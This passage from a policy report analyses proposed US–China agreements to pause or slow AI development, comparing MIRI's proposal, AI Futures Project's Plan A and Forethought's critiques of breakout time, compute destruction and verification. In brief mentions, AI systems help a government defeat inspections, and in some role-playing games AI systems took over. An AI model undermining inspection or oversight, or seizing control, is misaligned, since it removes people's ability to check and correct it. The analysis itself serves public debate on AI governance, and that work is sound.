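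MIRI's proposed agreement would let most chips keep running existing models under supervision. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that this might make breakout time too short, and that breakout might take a decade or more if governments dismantled both the chips and the factories that make them. The paper accepts the risk to keep the benefits of existing AI, and expresses optimism that strong inspections and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough.

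Its rules would also move chips into fewer places, where they would be easier to watch and disable. This could prevent a defector from using some chips without destroying them, and it works best if other countries can act quickly, either at the site or remotely. But a government that openly withdrew could expel the inspectors and keep every chip that was on its soil.

Research restrictions would let people keep using the chips, but governments would have to monitor researchers. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Inspectors could interview them, and whistleblowers could report forbidden projects. These checks would miss more forbidden research if AI systems could do much of the work, as Barnett warned.

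Forethought thinks a hard cap weakens the case for banning research. MIRI still wants a ban because even slow progress accumulates and because one unexpected method could undo years of restraint. The disagreement matters most in a long pause. If efficiency grew 1.3-fold each year, it would less than double in two years but grow almost 14-fold in ten.

### Faster detection or an earlier restart

Governments could accept shorter breakouts and try to catch them sooner. In the example of the 10,000-chip cluster, the training run takes 290 days at the start, 145 after one year and 72 after two. If a response takes 120 days, inspectors initially have 170 days to find the run, and 25 days a year later. During the second year, the run becomes shorter than 120 days, so the response would come too late even if inspectors found the run on its first day.

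To keep up, governments would have to cut both the time inspectors need to find a breach and the time a response takes by half every year. Some of the agreement's deadlines would also need to change. A country that secretly diverted declared chips to a 290-day run would have to file at least three register updates during the run, but a 36-day run could start and finish between two updates.

Inspectors would also have to find smaller clusters. MIRI thinks intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. After an eightfold gain in efficiency, 1,250 of these chips could complete a training run in 290 days that once took 10,000 chips the same time. A country willing to wait could therefore use a site much easier to hide.

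An earlier restart avoids the years in which breakouts would be fastest. Suppose two governments decide to end the pause before either could train the 10²⁸ FLOP system in less than 60 days. With two million chips each and no growth in hardware, they would have to restart within 15 months if algorithmic efficiency doubled every year. If it grew 1.3-fold a year, they could wait about three years and four months.

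They would need to choose a date before knowing which rate was right. If they chose 15 months and progress turned out to be slow, they would give up about two years of safety research. An early restart also conflicts with the purpose of MIRI's agreement, which is meant to last until researchers can build superintelligence safely, possibly for decades. In Gan's simulations, shorter pauses left a higher risk of catastrophe.

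### When the limit reaches home computers

A cap that keeps falling eventually applies to hardware that ordinary people own. MIRI says an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs. If efficiency tripled every year and the cap fell to match, the limit on unregistered clusters would drop to the capacity of a fast home computer in three and a half years. Governments would then have to register millions of machines or leave some forbidden training unmonitored.

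*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives this as a reason to restrict research. According to the paper, monitoring consumer computers is probably infeasible and would be morally undesirable anyway. If the restrictions slowed efficiency growth to 1.3 times a year, the limit would take about 15 years to fall to the level of a home computer.

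Home computers might also be able to exceed the training cap before they can train a dangerous system. If a dangerous system takes 100 times as much compute as the cap allows, a home computer with a third of an H100's capacity would need a 4,800-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency to train it in a five-year run. That gain would take 12 years if efficiency doubled each year and 32 years if it grew 1.3-fold each year. Governments could stop lowering the cluster limit for a while and accept some illegal but harmless training on small machines. Larger groups of computers would become dangerous much sooner, because 1,000 home computers working together would need only a 4.8-fold gain.

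### Setting a cap without knowing the danger

Governments would have to choose a cap without knowing how much compute a dangerous system needs. MIRI describes its own limits as two gambles. The first is that training superintelligence takes more than 10²⁴ FLOP with the methods that exist when the agreement begins. The second is that it will still take more than 10²² FLOP, the level below which nobody checks a run, even with methods that researchers develop illegally.

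Hidden progress makes the second gamble harder to judge. Inspectors would get some warning of steady gains from the models they test, but they might get none of a single large discovery. The 2024 study of language models estimated that the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. If a secret laboratory made a similar discovery the day after an annual review, the cap could be seven times too high until somebody noticed.

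Members would also have a reason to conceal more efficient methods, because reporting one would tighten their own limits and reveal the method to their rival. Even a country that honestly wanted a lower cap could struggle to justify it, because the best evidence would be the method itself. MIRI's agreement protects whistleblowers and keeps the details of model tests secret by default, but both governments would still need enough evidence to approve a change.

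The cap does not have to be exact if governments leave a large enough margin. A cap at a hundredth of the dangerous level would leave room for algorithmic efficiency to double every year for six and a half years, or for two discoveries as large as the Transformer. For this reason, MIRI recommends setting the cap well below the compute used for today's best models, which it does not yet consider dangerous in the relevant sense. The margin protects against legal training that turns out more powerful than expected, but not against a defector with enough chips to ignore the cap.

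### Agreeing to every reduction

A cap that governments can lower is only useful if they lower it. Under MIRI's agreement, the United States or China could block any reduction, and an emergency cut would expire after 30 days unless both supported it. If either country benefited from a looser cap, it could keep that cap by withholding its approval, or demand something unrelated in return for approving a cut, such as relief from export controls.

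Governments could avoid some of this by reversing the default. They could agree at the start that the cap would halve each year unless both voted to keep it where it was. Either government could then preserve the reduction with a veto. By contrast, the main limits in the Iran deal expired unless the parties agreed on something new.

An automatic schedule could tighten the cap too quickly or too slowly. Suppose the cap halved every year while efficiency grew only 1.3-fold a year. After three years, the best new legal model would be about as capable as one trained with 27% of the original cap. If efficiency tripled each year instead, it would be about as capable as one trained with 3.4 times the original cap. The technical body could recommend corrections, but governments would then have to negotiate over uncertain measurements again.

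### The cost of staying in

Countries that comply would also give up benefits each time they lowered the cap, if better methods could produce safer medical tools or cheaper software within the original limit. MIRI accepts that a threshold set too low would waste a huge amount of value.

The repeated game described earlier shows how this could affect the agreement. With payoffs of 3 for joint compliance, 1 for a race and 9 for defecting alone, governments needed to put a weight of at least 0.75 on the future to keep cooperating. If lost benefits reduced the value of compliance to 2.5, they would need a weight of about 0.81. A government with a weight of 0.78 would then leave an agreement it had previously kept, even if the payoff for defecting had not grown.

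Exemptions could prevent some of that loss. MIRI's agreement would let the technical body approve larger runs for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests. People could also keep using models trained before the agreement. Every exemption would give inspectors more to check, because a developer might describe a general-purpose system as a medical one.

The agreement also makes legal withdrawal less attractive. According to MIRI, a country would have to give 12 months' notice, and the other members could use that time to make sure it did not keep the ability to pursue superintelligence. A country that wanted to leave to use its accumulated chips would therefore have a strong incentive to break the agreement without giving notice.

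## Building more computing power during a slowdown

Removing chips lengthens breakout time, but it also takes computing power away from businesses, the public and safety researchers. Plan A, which AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would instead have the United States and China hold back new algorithms while the world's computing power grew about 10,000-fold. Most of the new chips would be in data centres that the two countries could monitor and, if the agreement failed, destroy.

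### How Plan A would work

Plan A is AI Futures Project's recommendation, written as a year-by-year story called AI 2040. The group gives something like it only a 5% to 20% chance of happening. In the story, companies are on course to build superintelligence in about 2030 when the two governments agree to slow down.

The governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that both can inspect. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the story's text, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the authors think governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The governments then raise a shared ceiling on AI capability until the mid-2030s, when AI systems reach the level of top human experts. The authors consider such systems weak enough for people to control with careful security.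 Huge numbers of them would work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. Development would resume around 2040 if they had solved it, and the pause would continue if they had not.

Astral Codex Ten gives three main reasons against planning a much longer wait. The agreement might collapse, as several arms control treaties have. A project using untraced chips might succeed after a decade or more. Better chips and algorithms might eventually let someone train a dangerous system on equipment that a university could afford. Plan A therefore accepts much of the argument that a pause gets harder to keep over time, and it aims to finish the work before the pause fails.

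Companies would have to publish their training methods and code, but trained models and customers' conversations would stay confidential. The countries in the agreement would examine each new method and ban any they thought too dangerous to use. The publication requirement is also meant to make companies invest less in new methods, since competitors could copy them immediately.

### The case for more chips

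The main argument for letting chips accumulate is that governments can control chips better than they can control ideas. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, points out in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2026 (*AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*) that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He estimates that large data centres hold about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress. A government can guard or destroy those buildings.

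Another coauthor has estimated that 38% of progress would reach secret projects if companies published their research. The estimate assumes that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data, and that about two-thirds of that half would leak. It attributes the other half to training compute, of which only about a tenth would leak, through stolen models. If algorithms and data supplied nine-tenths of progress instead, the same leak rates would give about 61%.

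Extra chips could also make it practical to use safer but less efficient AI designs. Today's leading models do much of their reasoning in text that people can read, which makes dangerous plans easier to notice. Future designs might reason in streams of numbers that nobody can read, because that is more efficient. If readable reasoning needed ten times as much compute for the same capability, 17 months of growth would supply it in the early 2030s of Plan A, when compute grows about fivefold a year. At the slower growth assumed after 2034, it would take about five years.

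Kokotajlo also suspects that new designs are more dangerous than larger versions of familiar ones, since a new design can break safety methods that worked before. A third benefit of extra chips is that they would give countries more reason to stay in the agreement. In the story, AI makes the economy grow so fast that output nearly doubles in some years. In the repeated game, this growth would raise the payoff from complying, whereas a falling training cap lowers it.

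### The dry tinder objection

In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought in July 2026, Tom Davidson objects that the extra chips would make things far more dangerous if the slowdown broke down. He worries about an intelligence explosion, meaning very fast AI progress driven by AI systems that do AI research themselves. Plan A is meant to prevent this, but it would leave the world with much more hardware that could power such an explosion. Davidson compares this to holding a fire outside a city while filling the city with dry tinder.

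AI Futures Project expects compute to grow by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033, and by 0.1 to 0.3 a year from 2034 to 2040. Forethought takes 0.2 for the later period and counts one more year of fast growth between the two:

- From 2030 to 2033, 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 orders of magnitude, or roughly 100-fold.
- From 2033 to 2040, 0.7 + 6 × 0.2 = 1.9 orders of magnitude, or roughly another 100-fold.

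AI Futures Project also estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Two tenfold increases by 2033 would make it about 25 times as fast (5²), and four by 2040 would make it about 600 times as fast (5⁴). The table applies this estimate to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030. Its last column uses the weaker rule from Gan's model, in which research speed rises with the square root of compute.

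| Year of breakdown | Compute relative to 2030 | Speed relative to 2030 | Length of the explosion | Length under the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 25 | 15 days | 37 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 625 | 14 hours | 4 days |

These lengths are very uncertain. Across the full range of growth after 2034, the speed-up by 2040 could be from about 240-fold to 1,600-fold. The fivefold rule might also fail long before compute has grown 10,000-fold, because some experiments take time however many chips are available. In a milder example from Kokotajlo, countries a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033. But even the square-root rule leaves only a few days by 2040, less time than governments usually need to agree that someone has broken a treaty.

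New training methods would add to the risk from extra hardware. Companies would keep publishing methods that the agreement forbade them to use, and a defector could adopt all of them at once. If these methods together made training ten times as efficient, and this sped up an intelligence explosion as much as ten times the compute would, the 15 days estimated for 2033 would shrink to three. More companies and countries would also have enough chips and knowledge to try.

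Forethought concludes that a race after an agreement broke down would be more dangerous than a race with no prior agreement, and that the prospect of such a race makes the agreement less stable. A government that thinks its rival could have superintelligence within a week may start racing first out of fear. As in the earlier games, the added danger could also deter a government from defecting, but only if it doubts it could control what it built.

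How much the extra computing power matters also depends on what would have happened without Plan A. If an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster could hardly raise the risk. But if the risk of extinction was 10% and a shortage of computing power would have prevented an explosion, Plan A could create the danger of one.

### Data centres within the rival's reach

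Plan A addresses this problem with mutually assured compute destruction, an arrangement in which each side can destroy or disable the other's new data centres if the agreement fails. In the story, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, where Chinese forces could easily reach them, and China builds its own in Canada. Each country's chips also need regular coded messages from the other country to keep working.

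Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that either electronic switches or building data centres abroad might be enough, but that some people distrust the switches and others distrust building abroad. He wants to avoid a missile attack on data centres in northern Virginia, which could start a world war. If Chinese troops moved to seize American data centres in Mongolia, he expects the staff would wreck the chips before leaving. The economic loss would be enormous, but few people would need to die.

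After the destruction, each country would still have a reserve of chips in "cold storage", in proportion to what it had before the agreement. According to Forethought, the United States would have 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20%, but the United States would hold 80% of the reserves and China 8%. If the reserves returned total compute to its 2030 level, an intelligence explosion would again take about a year under the fivefold rule, ignoring the effect of better algorithms.

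The host countries would also gain power over the arrangement, since they could seize or damage the data centres. Kokotajlo sees this as a reason for them to agree to host. If Canada refused, he would look for another country. But he expects difficult negotiations over who may destroy what, and thinks disagreement on this could prevent a deal.

### Finding and stopping a breach in time

Because a breakout would take less time each year, detection and destruction would have to get faster. If the two together took three days, then under the fivefold rule inspectors would have about 12 days to notice a one-year explosion that started in 2033. By 2040 they would have no time, because the explosion would finish in 14 hours.

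Publishing research is partly meant to expose violations that inspectors would miss. Inspectors who visit once a month could miss work done between visits, and a few officials might mistake dangerous work for safety research. Kokotajlo prefers continuous public records of what the research data centres are doing, which rival companies and foreign governments would have strong reasons to study. Forethought doubts that any such system could be reliable enough against a government determined to defeat it, especially one with millions of expert-level AI systems to help. It therefore proposes that all AI systems refuse to look for weaknesses in the inspection system. A defector might also save its new models and methods before losing its data centres, which would give it a large lead in the race to rebuild.

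Even with perfect records, governments would still have to decide what counts as a breach. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted in July 2026, contrasts an intelligence explosion with a nuclear attack. Radar can detect missiles, and each side knows the other has radar, but governments would have to judge a suspected intelligence explosion by asking experts who often disagree.

In Plan A, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI systems that learn on the job. Chinese regulators think the work is safe, but American regulators want to stop it because changes after release could make earlier safety tests worthless. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until both agree to a ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that an agreement should set out how to resolve such disputes, and asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis".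 One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal.

A government that decides to act against a defector must still be able to reach its data centres. Forethought suggests that the defector might send troops to defend them or find a way to disable the electronic switches. It therefore proposes banning each country's forces from the area around its own data centres and from the country that hosts them. Reaching the data centres would be much harder with a third major power. If Europe put some of its data centres near the United States and some near China, the United States could not destroy all of them alone. It would have to trust China to destroy the rest, and China might have joined Europe in the breach.

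### Being willing to destroy

Iklé asked in 1961 what a government would do after it caught another one cheating. Forethought considers this problem the most serious weakness of mutually assured compute destruction, because fear of retaliation discourages governments from punishing a cheat.

Fear of retaliation deters the United States and Russia from launching nuclear missiles at each other, which is the act both want to prevent. Under Plan A, the forbidden act is an intelligence explosion, and the country enforcing the agreement would have to strike first. If the United States cheated, China would know that destroying American data centres would lead the United States to destroy Chinese ones. Fear of retaliation would therefore discourage China from enforcing the agreement.

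China would also gain little in the race by acting. The United States might already have better models and could save copies of them. If the new data centres were destroyed, China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. The chip factories and robots that could quickly rebuild the data centres would also have to be destroyed, and by the late 2030s these factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips, and expects vastly more pressure against destroying an economy.

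A simple calculation shows how this threat could weaken over time. Suppose a country would lose everything it values if its rival's breakout succeeded, and that destroying the data centres would certainly stop it. Let q be the chance that the breakout would otherwise succeed, and D the share of what the country values that it would lose by acting. Acting is worthwhile only when:

q > D

If acting would make the country lose a tenth of everything it values, it should act once it puts the danger above 10%. If the economy later depends on AI so heavily that the loss would be 40%, the country should tolerate any danger below 40%. If destruction had only a 50% chance of stopping the rival, those thresholds would rise to about 18% and 57%. A defector could therefore create more danger in 2038 than in 2031 without provoking a response, although its breakout would also be faster.

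Kokotajlo acknowledges that the costs would be huge and keep growing. He told 80,000 Hours that this is partly intentional, because it stops governments from threatening to destroy each other's compute over a tariff. He thinks a government would still bear those costs if a rival did something truly frightening, and could respond to lesser provocations with ordinary diplomacy.

Kokotajlo also described a case in which the threat fails. After several years, a new American president favours rapid development, and companies claim to have found a safe path to superintelligence. Other governments are unconvinced but think things will probably go well, so they do nothing. He considers this better than today's race, since researchers would have had years to test and criticise the safety claims. He may be right about the overall risk, but the agreement would still have failed, and the next stage of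 development would use all the accumulated chips.

A country might also be tempted to carry out the threat when nobody had cheated. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain by triggering the destruction of both countries' compute. China might also worry that an unstable American president would trigger the destruction for no good reason. The reserves would make triggering it less tempting for China, because they would leave China further behind in AI, though not in industries that need few chips.

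Forethought suggests that, as the danger grows, governments could make the threat believable by letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. A cheat could then no longer count on politicians hesitating. But an automatic response would remove the time to recognise a false alarm, and Schell saw that time as the main benefit of giving up finished weapons.

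### Freezing hardware instead

Davidson's alternative is to ban new chips and chip factories and advance slowly through better software. If the agreement broke down, the countries would have only about as many chips as they started with. Even if compute then grew fivefold a year, the fastest rate in Plan A, a 100-fold increase would take almost three years. Under Plan A, a country that defected in 2033 would have that extra compute immediately.

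Kokotajlo called this "a very reasonable alternative plan", but told 80,000 Hours he preferred his own for several reasons. Better algorithms would permanently raise the capability of AI systems, and new designs might break existing safety methods. Without more chips, a safety method that needed ten times the compute would slow the work tenfold. Countries would also get less economic growth, so they would have less reason to stay in the agreement.

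The choice between the two plans depends partly on which kind of defection is more dangerous. Building more chips makes an open withdrawal or a general breakdown more dangerous, because everyone who leaves can use the accumulated hardware. Improving algorithms helps a secret project more than building chips does, because such a project has few chips but can use any method that leaks.

Forethought would limit those leaks by improving security and favouring methods that work only with huge numbers of chips. Developers could also design software and hardware together, so that the newest methods ran badly on the chips a secret project might have. Gundlach and colleagues found that some methods help large runs far more than small ones, which suggests that favouring methods that need many chips is possible. But developers would have to find such methods that were also safe, and Davidson expects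 that software-first progress would push them toward smaller models with unreadable reasoning.

Kokotajlo argues that if a small secret project could reach superintelligence in two years, large open projects could do it much sooner, and that people often misjudge how these two dangers are related. In Plan A's story about a secret Chinese project, the project has 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. Under the fivefold rule, a project with all 200 million would be about 66 times as fast, so it could do the secret project's two years of work in 11 days. Conversely, if the large project needed a year, the small one would need 66 years without help. Someone who fears small secret projects should therefore also fear a country openly turning its whole stock of chips to AI research.

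Davidson is unsure which plan is safer, but would start with software because that choice is easier to reverse. If governments later needed more compute for safety, they could build it, though this would take time. If they had started with hardware and then found they could not reliably detect a breach, they would have to persuade everyone to destroy extremely valuable data centres and factories. The software path is harder to reverse in one respect, because a dangerous method would stay available once it leaked.

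### Shutting AI development down

A full shutdown, which Plan A calls Plan S, would stop progress in hardware and software. A version that halted training but left chip factories running would add to the stock of chips that could speed up AI development if the halt ended, without providing the benefits of more capable AI. A stricter version would destroy most AI chips and dismantle the factories and machines that make them. One supporter of this version estimates that rebuilding the supply chain and training advanced systems again would take 10 to 20 years, which would give governments time to negotiate a new agreement if the first one failed.

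Kokotajlo's main objection is that a shutdown would probably end before anyone had made advanced AI safe, and that development would then resume at full speed. He told 80,000 Hours that he might change his mind if he became convinced that shutdown agreements could last for decades. He also thinks small secret projects could matter more under a shutdown. Legal projects that keep advancing can stay ahead of a secret one, but if they stop completely, even a slow secret project may eventually pass them.

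The secret project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would start with 0.25% of the world's stock. If legal compute grew 100-fold, that share would fall to 0.0025%. If governments instead dismantled 99% of legal compute, the secret project would have a quarter as much compute as everyone else combined. It would train no faster, but it would have far less competition, and the other countries would have no large data centres with which to respond.

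Supporters of dismantling reply that the project would also find it harder to use any advantage it gained. It could not take over a huge existing stock of chips and robots, so it would need to build new industries that other countries could see. Its chips might wear out within about five years, with no factories to make replacements. Governments that had destroyed their own chip industries would probably take a suspected secret project very seriously. The two sides therefore disagree about whether a secretly built system could gain decisive power through software alone or would first need factories, robots and many more chips.

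### How likely the agreement is to fail

One of Plan A's authors estimates a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or degrade significantly in its first ten years. If the risk were constant, it would be about 6.7% a year, and about half of the failures in that decade would come in the first four years. But if the temptation to leave grows as compute accumulates, more of the failures would come later, when an intelligence explosion would be fastest.

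Expecting a pause to fail can also help make it fail. In the repeated game, when defecting alone was worth 9, cooperation needed a weight of 0.75 on the future. This yearly risk would lower a weight of 0.8 to just under that level.

The estimates for secret projects are lower. One author, drawing on the team's modelling, gives about a 10% chance that such a project would reach the level of top human experts by 2040 undetected. Another gives about a 20% chance that a secret project would overtake the legal ones or come close enough to force the other governments to act. These estimates do not necessarily conflict, because the second can include projects that inspectors find.

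These are all personal judgements about an agreement nobody has tried. AI Futures Project has also run about ten role-playing games that began with the United States and China favouring something like Plan A. According to 80,000 Hours, these went much better on average than games without that starting point. But in roughly two of them, governments limited compute without seeing how companies used it and made little progress on safety. A new American administration then lifted the limits, and AI systems took over soon afterwards. About ten games are too few to show how often this would happen, but players did abandon restraint after a change of government, without any secret project forcing them to.

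On these estimates, a breakdown is more likely than a successful secret project. That favours Davidson's plan, because extra chips make a breakdown worse. But the estimates are for Plan A, which limits progress on algorithms partly to slow secret projects. If governments froze chips and let software advance, a breakdown would be less dangerous and a secret project more likely to succeed. Nobody has published comparable estimates for that plan.
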